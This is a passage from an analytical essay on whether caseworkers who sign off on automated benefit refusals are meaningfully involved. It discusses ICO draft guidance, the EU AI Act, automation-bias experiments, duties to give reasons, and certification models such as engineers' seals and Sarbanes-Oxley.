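The reviewer should apply the criteria every time she decides about someone, before the decision takes effect, and the organisation should keep a record of her involvement. In one of the ICO's examples, a manager reviews clocking-in data and then decides to warn an employee for being late, which counts as a human decision. Designing the system does not count as involvement, because it happens long before anyone's case comes up. Entering data for the system to process does not count either.

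The draft also rejects occasional spot checks as meaningful involvement. If an office checks nine refusals out of ninety, the other 81 are still solely automated. This seems right, because the protection belongs to each claimant, and a careful review of one person's file does nothing for another whose file went unchecked. A manager can still use spot checks and planted errors to measure how well her tool and staff perform.

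Parts of the draft fit awkwardly with existing practice. Under a strict reading of the fourth criterion, the reviewer should understand the system's outputs, but the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) hides its fraud model's score from the employees who review requests for advances. DWP could answer that its employee decides on the evidence without relying on the score, and a sensible regulator would accept this. The rule on data entry also fits awkwardly, because people who only enter data may have more influence than those who review the result. Polish job counsellors, for example, often settled a jobseeker's profile through the answers they ticked.

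The fifth criterion has a more serious flaw. It refers to the data "on which the decision was based", and the tool based its flag on two claims from one address. A caseworker could check both claims, confirm the address and arguably satisfy the criterion without reading the brother's letter, which the tool never used. The 2018 European guidelines avoid this problem by requiring reviewers to consider all the relevant data.

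### Decision support

Organisations have an incentive to describe a tool as an aid to human decisions, and this seems to affect what they report. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) reports that only 1 per cent of British businesses, and 10 per cent of large ones, said in 2024 that they used automated decision-making. The ICO notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support", and infers that solely automated decisions are rare because people stay involved in most systems.

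Inside Privacy reports that many employers described their recruitment tools as decision support, but the ICO found that there was often no meaningful human involvement. Recruitment is only one field, and no similar investigation of benefits offices is available. Still, an organisation's own description of its tools is poor evidence of how much its staff decide.

### The status of the guidance

The guidance is still a draft. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May, and the ICO's list of planned publications, *Technology*, gives "Winter 2026" for the final version. A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the regulator's products on automated decisions as "forthcoming".

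The regulator is preparing a statutory code of practice, which it will take into account when it enforces the law. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, reports that the regulator has been collecting evidence for the code on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf. The new Articles also let ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement and what does not. Ministers could use this power to rule out rubber-stamping, or to approve a form of review that a court might have called symbolic.

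### The four caseworkers under the draft criteria

If the caseworker has been properly trained, the draft criteria give different results for her four ways of approving the same refusal. Some of these results depend on her supervisor, whose consent she needs for an override.

| Caseworker | Assessed the claim | Used the evidence in the file | If the supervisor considers requests fairly | If the supervisor always refuses |
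|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never opened the file | No | No | Solely automated | Solely automated |
| Relied on the tool's record | No, only the tool | No | Solely automated | Solely automated |
| Read and agreed | Yes | Yes | Human decision | Doubtful |
| Read and disagreed | Yes | Yes | Probably a human decision | Solely automated |

The first two results are easy. A caseworker who signs off on a file without opening it has reviewed nothing. One who checked the tool's record has made a judgment about the tool, perhaps a good one, but not about the claim. If spot checks on other people's claims cannot make the refusal of this man's claim a human decision, statistics about other people's claims can hardly do so.

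The caseworker who read the claim and agreed came closest to endorsing the refusal. But if her supervisor always rejects changes, she has no authority to alter it, so she fails the third criterion and the refusal may count as solely automated despite her careful work. Nothing the claimant could have shown her would have changed the result, so this classification makes more sense from his side than from hers, since the supervisor's habit played no part in what she did. The supervisor might supply the missing authority, but only by looking at the claim.

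The result is worse for the caseworker who disagreed. She assessed the claim and understood the evidence, and if the supervisor would have considered her request fairly, she could also have influenced the outcome. In that case the refusal probably counts as a human decision, even though the only human who looked at it thought it was wrong. The criteria require that she had the opportunity to judge the claim and took it, but not that the decision she signed matched her judgment.

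The man with the letter may even be better off if nobody is legally considered to have judged his claim, because he then has a right to make his case and to have a human intervene. If the caseworker's involvement counts, he has no such right under these provisions, though he can still use the ordinary appeal.

One argument for open automation is that it gives officials more time for each contested claim. If the tool decides all ninety claims alone and five people object, an official with 450 minutes has 90 minutes for each objection, whereas the caseworker averaged five minutes per claim. But this arrangement helps only those who object. Claimants who are ill or assume that the computer must be right may never object, and those who do may go without money while they wait. When a claim is for a person's only income, it would be safer to have the official look for contrary evidence in every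 file before a refusal takes effect.

### Rules that apply with or without a human

Some newer rules, such as the EU's AI Act, avoid the incentive because their duties depend on what a system is used for, whether or not a human signs. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

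If a supervisor refuses every override, it would be hard to argue that the caseworker has the required authority. "Support" could be read to include enough time to review each file. Awareness of automation bias is a weaker remedy, because a caseworker who knows about the bias may still have only two minutes for a file.

The Act exempts some systems on the high-risk list if they do not materially influence decisions, for example because they only do preparatory work. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, as the fraud tool does, so it does not bring back the old incentive for such systems.

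These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as benefits. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026. The European Commission also proposed in November 2025 to reword Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, October 2026) still described Article 22 as a restriction on decisions without meaningful human involvement.

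Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect for federal departments in 2019, covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them, so adding a caseworker does not take a system out of the directive. A department first assesses a system's likely impact and assigns it one of four levels. The system may decide alone at the lower two levels, but a human must make the final decision at the upper two, where a mistake would do the most damage. Other requirements, such as outside review, also increase with the impact. Unless somebody checks, however, a department might treat an official's click as a final human decision.

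In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued rules for US federal agencies' use of AI. Under these rules, AI counts as high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety, whether or not a human oversees the decision. Agencies must test high-impact systems before use, monitor them, train their operators, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. They had a year to comply, and officials can grant waivers.

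The American test has a loophole similar to the problem with "draws strongly". An agency can argue that the output was one factor among many and so not a principal basis, and the caseworker's signature would support that argument. The rules are also instructions to agencies rather than a statute, so a claimant harmed by a breach may find them hard to enforce.

### Green's objection

Better criteria will not help if people cannot do what the criteria require. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). His argument runs roughly as follows:

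1. Policies that require human oversight assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
2. The evidence suggests that people mostly cannot do this.
3. The policies therefore give little protection against flawed algorithms.
4. They do make such algorithms look safe, so agencies adopt tools they should have rejected and avoid responsibility for the harm.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes Green's conclusion that human oversight policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". The overseer may then become a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for the failures of a system they had little control over.

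The second premise is too general. Allegheny's hotline staff caught many scores that were too low, but most of the bail judges in one study did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. People can evidently oversee algorithms well in some offices and not in others. If a rule requires oversight everywhere, a claimant can't use it to tell which kind of office they are dealing with.

Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies of people working with AI. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. That is a demanding comparison, because a combination can fall short of the AI alone and still beat an unaided official. The shortfall was largest in tasks that involved making decisions. Adding people made results worse when the AI was better than they were, but the combination did better than either alone when people were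 better than the AI. The results suggest that the caseworker is likely to add something if a file contains evidence the tool lacks, such as the letter, and likely to do harm if she second-guesses the tool's statistics.

Defenders of oversight can reply that a flawed tool is worse with no human overseer than with an imperfect one. That is often true once the department has bought the tool, but Green objects that the promise of oversight makes the purchase more likely. Before an agency uses an algorithm, he would require it to justify using one at all, provide evidence that its planned form of oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review.

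Another reply is that the fourth premise describes bad law that has since improved. In Amsterdam, using a token reviewer did not exempt Uber from the rules on automated decisions, and under the ICO's draft it would not exempt a British department. This is a fair answer to Green's worry about responsibility, as long as somebody enforces the rules. The Uber drivers had to appeal to establish that three decisions were automated. Most people who get a refusal with an official's name on it have no reason to suspect that Article 22 or its British successor might apply.

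Green's proposal seems the best part of his argument, because it does not depend on whether people are generally good at oversight. Before launch, a department could plant errors under the workload it intends to impose and see whether its caseworkers catch them. If they do not, it should change the workload or the tool before it asks anyone to sign.

### Humanwashing

Wilson and colleagues object to the phrase "human in the loop" and call its loose use "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. The phrase comes from control engineering, where a sensor sends information to an operator and the operator sends instructions back to the machine. They argue that decision systems have no such return path. The phrase's everyday meaning adds to the confusion, since a colleague who keeps you "in the loop" is informing you and does not normally expect you to act. A department can therefore use the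 phrase for an official who controls decisions or for one who is only informed of them.

They also say that the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, would have rewarded such vagueness. It would have excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to describe their systems that way. They advise readers to ask what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it. If the human has no evident effect on decisions, the claim of human involvement is probably humanwashing.

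The advice is good, but a reviewer who has "no evident effect" may still be doing her job perfectly. For example, a caseworker might read every file and change nothing because she finds all ninety flags correct.

### The law commissions

Data protection law leaves open whether a public authority may hand a decision to a computer. A department might provide every safeguard in Articles 22A to 22D and still breach the rule against delegation or its duty to inquire.

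The law commissions of England and Wales and of New Zealand are both reviewing automated decisions by government. They could recommend a statute that states which decisions a system may make alone and which need an official. Where an official is needed, Parliament would still have to say what she must do before she signs, because a caseworker who never opened the file can satisfy a rule that requires only a human decision.

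## Rules that require officials to give reasons for agreeing

An obvious safeguard is to require an official to write down her reasons before she signs. Lawyers usually defend this duty on the ground that a claimant can afterwards dispute the reasons and a court can check them. But the duty may also improve the decision, provided the official knows before she opens the file that somebody will read what she writes.

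### How writing a reason can change a decision

American judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning that when they try to write out the reasons for their conclusion, they find that the reasons don't support it, so they reconsider. The caseworker with the ninety files might have the same experience. To explain why the man with the letter loses his benefit, she has to state the evidence that he claimed twice. If she looks for that evidence in his file, she will come across his brother's letter.

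In *Giving Reasons* (1995), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer described another way that reasons constrain the people who give them. A reason is normally more general than the decision it supports, so it commits the person who gives it to a view about other cases. A caseworker who refuses a claim and writes "second claim from the same address" has committed herself to refusing anyone who lives with a brother who has already claimed. When she sees the reason in writing, she may realise that she doesn't think such people should be refused.

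It also matters when an official learns that she will have to explain her decision. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) reviews experiments in which people expected to justify their judgments to someone. They gave less weight to whatever they had learned first, and they thought more thoroughly and self-critically. The benefits were usually greatest when people knew before deciding that they would have to justify themselves, and did not know the views of the person they would answer to. In one of the original experiments, by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the order of the evidence still swayed people who learned only after reading it that they would have to explain themselves.

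The caseworker learns that the tool has flagged a claim before she learns anything else about it. The flag might therefore influence her less if she knows beforehand that she will have to give reasons for agreeing with it. If she is asked for reasons only after she has signed, she is more likely to defend what she has already done. And if she writes for a supervisor who always rejects overrides, she knows that the supervisor wants her to agree with the tool.

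### Whether accountability reduces automation bias

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Researchers have therefore tried holding people accountable for their performance, mostly in simulated aircraft.

Rules that require officials to give reasons for agreeing are meant to reduce uncritical reliance on automated advice, which is a large problem. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students monitored gauges and a map during simulated flights. Half had an automated aid, and they knew that it could be wrong but that the gauges were always right. The aid made six recommendations that the gauges or the map contradicted. The students followed 3.92 of them on average, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Students with the aid also missed an average of 2.44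 of six events that it failed to report, whereas students without it missed only 0.18 of the same events.

Those students underestimated the aid, guessing that its instructions were right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent. They also did better with it overall, handling about 89 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 84 for students without it. So the caseworker may distrust her tool, do better with it on average, and still follow it when the evidence plainly contradicts it.

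In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick made some participants in a similar task accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Both groups showed less automation bias than participants who were not accountable. The study also found that people followed wrong instructions partly because they had not considered the other information and partly because they believed the aid was more likely to be right than they were. A duty to give reasons addresses the first cause fairly directly, because an official has to look at the evidence to write about it. It may do little about the second, because she could read the letter, describe it accurately and still assume that the tool must have had better information.

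Professional pilots responded differently. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in a simulator. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this only when they analysed the results afterwards, so the feeling may not have caused the checking, and conscientious pilots may just be more likely to do both.

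Caseworkers probably resemble the pilots more than the students. They already have supervisors, and claimants already appeal against their decisions, so they may not notice one more demand for an explanation. Wilkins tested a milder form of accountability, with nobody in authority in the room. Of 40 people who played a computer game with an automated partner, half expected an interview afterwards and half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups shared different amounts of resources and got different scores, but did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their play or in how demanding they found the game. The comparison is hard to interpret because the groups differed both in whether they expected questions and in whether they thought anyone was recording their play.

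These experiments provide modest evidence that requiring officials to give reasons would help, but none of them involved officials deciding about real people.

### Reasons for rejecting only

Many departments wrongly require officials to give reasons for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one. Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends what officials should do about particular migrants. EIN, an information service on immigration law, cites training documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained. An official who rejects a recommendation must write an explanation and tick boxes to indicate her reasons, but "no explanation is required" if she accepts it. The Home Office maintains that a human reviews every recommendation.

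An older Home Office tool sorted visa applications into red, amber and green, partly by nationality. EIN considers IPIC more opaque because it proposes specific enforcement actions and draws on several sources of data. The Home Office released some documents about IPIC with passages blacked out, and in 2024 the ICO ruled that it could withhold those passages to protect the operation of immigration controls. A migrant may therefore be unable to learn how IPIC reached its recommendation. An official who accepts the recommendation does not have to record why.

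Polish job counsellors worked under a similar rule and seldom changed a profile openly. A small calculation shows how the rule tilts decisions even when an official is conscientious. Suppose the caseworker would willingly spend 20 minutes of her day to avoid one wrong decision, and that explaining an override takes her 6 minutes. Let *p* be the chance, as she sees it, that the tool is wrong. An override prevents a mistake with probability *p* and causes one with probability 1 − *p*, so it is worth the trouble to her only if

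20*p* − 20(1 − *p*) > 6

The official will override a refusal only if *p*, her estimate of the probability that it is wrong, is above 0.65. She will therefore approve a refusal that she thinks is 60 per cent likely to be wrong. If an approval also took six minutes to explain, she would override whenever she thought the tool was more likely wrong than right.

An experiment with 2,784 people supports the idea that extra work discourages people from disagreeing. In *Bias in the Loop*, Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) had participants check suggestions from an AI system, and required some of them to correct any error they reported. Those participants engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions. The extra work was correcting an error rather than explaining a disagreement, but in both cases people can avoid it by agreeing.

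Requiring reasons only from officials who disagree with a tool has some merit. Overrides can be careless or prejudiced, as the studies of judges found, and written explanations help a department learn where its tool fails. English planning law has a defensible version of this practice. Councillors who follow their planning officers' advice can usually rely on the reasons in the officers' report, while councillors who reject it may have to supply their own. In *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017), the UK Supreme Court upheld a ruling against councillors who had approved a large development in protected countryside without adequately explaining why they departed from their officers' advice.

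That arrangement works because the officers have studied the application and written an argument that anybody can read, which councillors adopt when they agree. An official who accepts a bare score, or a recommendation from a tool that nobody outside the department can examine, has no such argument to adopt.

A department that requires reasons only for overrides gives officials an incentive to agree with the tool. It could remove that incentive by requiring no reasons at all, but it would lose the explanations of overrides and get no extra judgment in return. It would do better to base the requirement on how the decision affects the person. A caseworker who takes away a benefit would have to explain why, whether or not the tool agreed with her, while one who grants a benefit could write a line or two. The person who loses a benefit loses the same money whether or not a computer proposed it,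 so it makes little sense for the right to an explanation to depend on that.

### Grounds other than the score

In *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin court allowed judges to consider risk scores at sentencing but asked those who follow a score to give reasons. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing from the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and a commercial risk tool called COMPAS, which had rated him high risk. Loomis argued that using COMPAS violated his right to due process. The tool's maker treated its workings as a trade secret, so he could not check how it had weighed the facts about him.

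The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use risk scores. A judge may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the score may not be the deciding factor in whether it is safe to supervise him in the community. The judge must also explain what other factors "independently support the sentence imposed". Reports that contain a score must carry written warnings, including one that the score identifies groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.

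IPIC's rule lets an official agree without giving reasons, whereas the *Loomis* rule requires a judge who agrees to give a justification that would hold without the score. For the caseworker, this would mean finding evidence in the file, apart from the flag, that the claim is a duplicate. The shared address wouldn't be enough, because the flag is based on little else. She would have to compare the two claims, and would find two different names and a letter that explains them.

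The rule that judges must cite factors independent of the COMPAS score has turned out easier to satisfy than it sounds. The sentencing judge later said that without COMPAS the sentence "would have been exactly the same", and the Supreme Court relied on this. The claim may well be true, but nobody can test it, and a judge who had relied heavily on the score could sincerely believe the same thing. The grounds a judge gives may also not be very independent. COMPAS uses a person's criminal record, so a judge who cites the record alongside the score may be counting the same facts twice. And every crime has some degree of seriousness, so a judge can always cite that as an independent factor.

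Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to say that judges may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it. The distinction is reasonable, but it is hard to see how someone reading a sentencing decision could tell which the judge had done. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, also writing separately, proposed a rule that is easier to check: judges would have to discuss on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the person before them. Her own court would have struggled to do this. She reports that the justices repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers, after the court had declined an offer from the company that made it to file a brief.

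### Designing the duty

A department that wants officials' reasons to reflect judgment can choose among several rules, some of which depend on others.

One option is to make the official record her own view first. The software hides the recommendation until she has entered a provisional decision and a sentence supporting it. She then sees the recommendation and can change her decision, but must explain why if she does. Both versions stay in the record, so a manager can see how often the tool changes her decisions and whether it improves them. The caseworker with the ninety files would still know that the tool had flagged every claim in her queue, so the department would have to mix in unflagged claims, much as the Department for Work and Pensions does with its control cases.

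In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested ways to make people think before accepting advice. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and tried to reduce the meals' carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These participants followed wrong advice less often than people who immediately got the advice with an explanation, though they still followed some of it. Participants also disliked the versions that helped most. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than people who don't, so a rule based on these methods might not help all officials equally.

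An official who decides first may cling to a poor judgment. The Swedish caseworkers might have made worse decisions this way, since they were worse than their tool at judging who could find work without help. Deciding first suits the man with the letter better, because his case depends on a document the official can read herself.

A second possibility is to tie the reasons to facts in the file. A rule could require the caseworker to name the document that most favours the claimant and say why it is not enough. If she writes "none" when the file contains the letter, anyone who opens the file can see that her statement is false. A box marked "all evidence considered" gives a reviewer nothing to check. She is also more likely to look for evidence against the refusal if she has to report the best of it, whereas someone who only has to support the refusal can stop at the shared address.

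A duty to give reasons means little without a limit on caseload. An official who now handles ninety claims in 450 minutes could handle only thirty if she spent ten minutes reading each file and five writing her reasons. With a cap of thirty, the department would need three caseworkers for every one it has now. If it required reasons without reducing the workload, officials would probably write the same sentence ninety times. The department should set the cap by timing people who are doing the job properly, because officials now work faster partly by leaving files unread.

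Departments also tend to examine overrides, which are rare and come with an explanation, and so miss the mistakes an official makes by agreeing with the tool. Each month, a reviewer could take a random sample of 30 refusals that an official had approved and decide them afresh, without seeing what the tool or the caseworker had concluded. If 5 per cent of the official's refusals are wrong, the sample has about a 79 per cent chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of containing at least one of them. *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper for the campaigning organisation Open Rights Group, proposes regular audits of public AI systems for as long as they are in use. Those audits would examine the software, and an audit of agreements would also examine the people who use it.

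An official who writes an honest reason for disagreeing needs to be able to act on it. A protected right to refuse would let her withhold her signature without losing pay or falling behind on a target. The claim would go to another official with her note. Like the German duty of remonstration, the right would make somebody else take a position, but it would apply to a tool's recommendation as well as a superior's order. An official could abuse the right by passing on every difficult file, so a manager would need to watch for that.

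Wisconsin's corrections department encouraged disagreement more mildly, by telling staff to expect to disagree with a risk tool in about 10 per cent of cases, according to the *Loomis* judgment. The figure shows nervous employees that overrides are a normal part of the work. Making it a target would be harmful, because an official who was short of overrides could choose cases at random to meet it.

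### Engineers' seals and company accounts

Finally, a department could ask for a personal certificate, in which the signer states what she did and accepts consequences if the statement is false. Two professions outside government have long used such certificates.

In the United States, a licensed engineer puts a personal seal on plans before anyone may build from them. The code of ethics of the National Society of Professional Engineers forbids members to sign any plan "not prepared under their direction and control". An engineer who seals a plan therefore vouches for how the work was done as well as for the result. Stamping a stranger's drawings for a fee breaks the rule even if the design is sound.

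In 1981 two suspended walkways in a Kansas City hotel fell and killed 114 people. The steel fabricator had changed how the walkways hung from the roof, which doubled the load on a connection that was already too weak. The engineers approved the drawings without calculating whether the connection could carry the load. Missouri revoked the licences of the project engineer, Daniel Duncan, and his superior, Jack Gillum, whose seal was on the plans. Gillum argued that he should not be held responsible for another engineer's failure. A state appeals court rejected this in 1988 because the law made the engineer who sealed the plans responsible for them.

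Applied literally, the engineers' rule would forbid the caseworker to sign anything the tool had prepared, because she does not direct the tool. Florida has a more useful version for engineers who take over plans that someone else has sealed. The new engineer must be able to show that he has in effect redone the original work, including the calculations. A caseworker who had looked at both claims and reached her own conclusion would meet that standard for a refusal. The standard is demanding, but it should be easier to meet for a benefit claim, which is much simpler than the plans for a hotel.

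Unlike the caseworker, the engineer also has both the power and a strong motive to refuse, because her employer cannot legally build without a seal and the licensing board can punish her for giving one improperly. If a department imposed similar penalties on its caseworkers without giving them the power to refuse, they would only take more of the blame.

The law on company accounts offers a model for more senior officials. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify in each annual and quarterly report that they have reviewed it and that, to their knowledge, it contains no materially false statement. They must also certify that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, have evaluated them, and have told the auditors about serious weaknesses and any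 fraud by managers. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. If the executive does so wilfully, the maximums rise to twenty years and $5 million.

Chief executives do not check every invoice, so they vouch largely for the system that checks them. The head of a benefits department could honestly do the same. Each quarter, she might certify how many minutes her staff had for each refusal, what share of planted errors they caught, and how often supervisors allowed them to override the automated decision. A department that gave its caseworkers five minutes per file would then have to publish that fact under a named person's signature.

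This model is weak because liability depends on what the signer knew. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the certification rules. Several of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty and testified against him, but he maintained that they had deceived him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count. Executives also commonly ask their subordinates to sign certificates, which can improve the information that reaches the top or just shift the legal risk to the subordinates. The head of a department might be tempted to do the same. A certificate that states measured facts, such as the minutes spent on each file, makes it harder for her to plead ignorance than one that states a belief.

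### Boilerplate and machine-written reasons

The main objection to all these rules is that officials will comply by writing reasons without considering the case. Reasons turn into stock phrases, such as the Kentucky judges' "flight risk", and an official can paste the same paragraph into a thousand refusals. This could be worse than giving no reasons, because a fluent paragraph makes it look as though somebody considered the case, and a court that presumes officials do their duty will be more likely to believe that somebody did.

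Until recently, a reader could often recognise boilerplate because it fitted every case equally well. Nobody could easily write an accurate paragraph about the brother's letter without reading it. A language model can now write that paragraph in seconds, citing the page, summarising the letter and explaining why an undated letter carries little weight. ChatGPT's one-line rationales for cancelling humanities grants were cruder. A detailed reason still helps the claimant, because he can dispute it, but it is no longer much evidence that an official read his file.

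An official should give her own reasons for agreeing with an automated decision because she has the power to decide, and the claimant is entitled to know whether she used it. If she signs a well-argued draft without assessing it, he can learn from it why someone might refuse his claim, but not whether anyone with authority thought it should be refused. This is a better ground for requiring her reasons than Mackenzie-Gray Scott's argument that AI cannot reason or explain its outputs intelligibly, while humans are good at giving reasons for what they have decided. That argument is out of date about what current models can write.

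Even judges have signed reasons they had not checked, as two American federal judges did in July 2025. Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew an opinion in a shareholders' lawsuit after a lawyer pointed out that it misstated the outcomes of cases and contained quotations that did not exist. Henry Wingate of Mississippi replaced an order that had blocked a state law on diversity programmes. The original named people who were not parties to the case and quoted words that were not in the law.

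Both judges explained themselves that October in letters that Senator Charles Grassley made public. An intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT for research, against the chambers' policy. A law clerk in Wingate's chambers had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order. Each judge said the document had gone out before the usual review. Wingate added a second check by another clerk and required staff to attach printed copies of the cases they cite.

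Federal judges have life tenure, trained assistants and a professional culture built around written reasons. If drafts can leave their chambers unchecked, a benefits office can hardly expect to do better. In both cases, lawyers for one side found the mistakes because they knew the material and had a client who stood to lose. Most benefits claimants have no lawyer to do this. Such mistakes are also avoidable. If the software had got its quotations right, both orders might still be in force, with nobody outside the chambers aware of how they were written.

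An official who does read a machine's draft may still be misled by it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and had to set out the evidence for and against their diagnoses. They were given a language model's advice, which they were free to ignore. For half the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those doctors averaged 73 per cent for their reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for doctors who got sound advice. All the doctors had to give reasons, so the trial cannot show whether those who got flawed advice would have done even worse without that requirement.

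### Questions that a draft cannot answer

A department could respond by asking some of the questions aloud. At the end of the working day, a senior colleague would pick two of the caseworker's refusals, open the files and ask her what most favoured the claimant and what would have changed her mind. University examiners do much the same when they suspect that a student didn't write the essay they submitted. The conversation takes a few minutes, and since the caseworker doesn't know which files will come up, she has a reason to read all of them.

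The questioner should let the official look at the file, because nobody remembers thirty claims in detail and forgetting them doesn't prove carelessness. The questioner can learn more by asking about something the written reasons leave out, such as whether the other claimant's name was different. An experienced official who has thought about the case can usually work out an answer, while one who has only approved a draft has to start from the beginning. A nervous but conscientious official may perform badly, so disciplining anyone over a single conversation would be unfair.

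Talking to the claimant before refusing the claim might be better still. He knows his own case, has every reason to point out a mistake, and is less likely than a colleague to accept a smooth answer. In a five-minute phone call he could say "That's my brother", and the caseworker would have to deal with it. Some people are too ill or frightened to argue over the phone, so a call cannot replace reading the file.

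A manager can test the draft and the official together by planting errors in which the software writes a persuasive refusal that leaves out the decisive document. Planted errors can also show which of the rules is worth having. If each of an office's twenty caseworkers gets one planted error a day, there will be 400 in twenty working days. Caseworkers could be required to write their own reasons on half of the days, chosen at random, and allowed to use the software's draft on the other half. The manager could then compare about 200 errors under each rule. If caseworkers caught 55 per cent of the errors under one rule and 40 per cent under the other, the difference would be very unlikely to have arisen by chance.

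Departments rarely know whether their rules about reasons have any effect, and they would learn more from a month of such testing than from issuing more guidance. If the testing shows that reasons written by hand add nothing, the department should drop the requirement and spend the time on reading.

### What the applicants pay in delay

All of these rules slow officials down, so applicants wait longer. If one caseworker receives ninety flagged claims a day and the department caps reviews at thirty without hiring anybody, the backlog grows by sixty claims a day. After twenty working days it reaches 1,200 claims, which the caseworker would need forty more days to clear even if no new ones came in.

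How much harm this does depends on who is in the queue. Only four or five of the caseworker's ninety claimants are likely to be entitled to the money, and they are the people careful reading protects. The man with the letter would be better off waiting eight weeks for a caseworker to read it and pay him than being refused immediately and spending six months on an appeal. But if she would have refused him anyway, an immediate refusal would be better, because he could begin his appeal eight weeks sooner. In a visa office where most applicants qualify, checking every file slowly would hold up thousands of people to protect a few, so it makes more sense to approve the clear cases quickly and save full reasons for refusals.

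A benefits department can also pay people at least part of their money while they wait. It would lose some to fraudsters and might never recover it, but the department that chose the tool would then bear the cost of checking, rather than someone who cannot pay his rent.

Mackenzie-Gray Scott describes a "verification-value paradox", in which checking an AI system's output takes longer than doing the work without it. Departments that buy a tool to save time have an obvious motive to leave checking time out of their estimates. With a cap of thirty, caseworkers could still use the fraud tool to decide which claims to look at first, and that may be worth paying for. But one person could no longer refuse ninety people in a day, and a department that wants the tool for that purpose should know this before it signs the contract.
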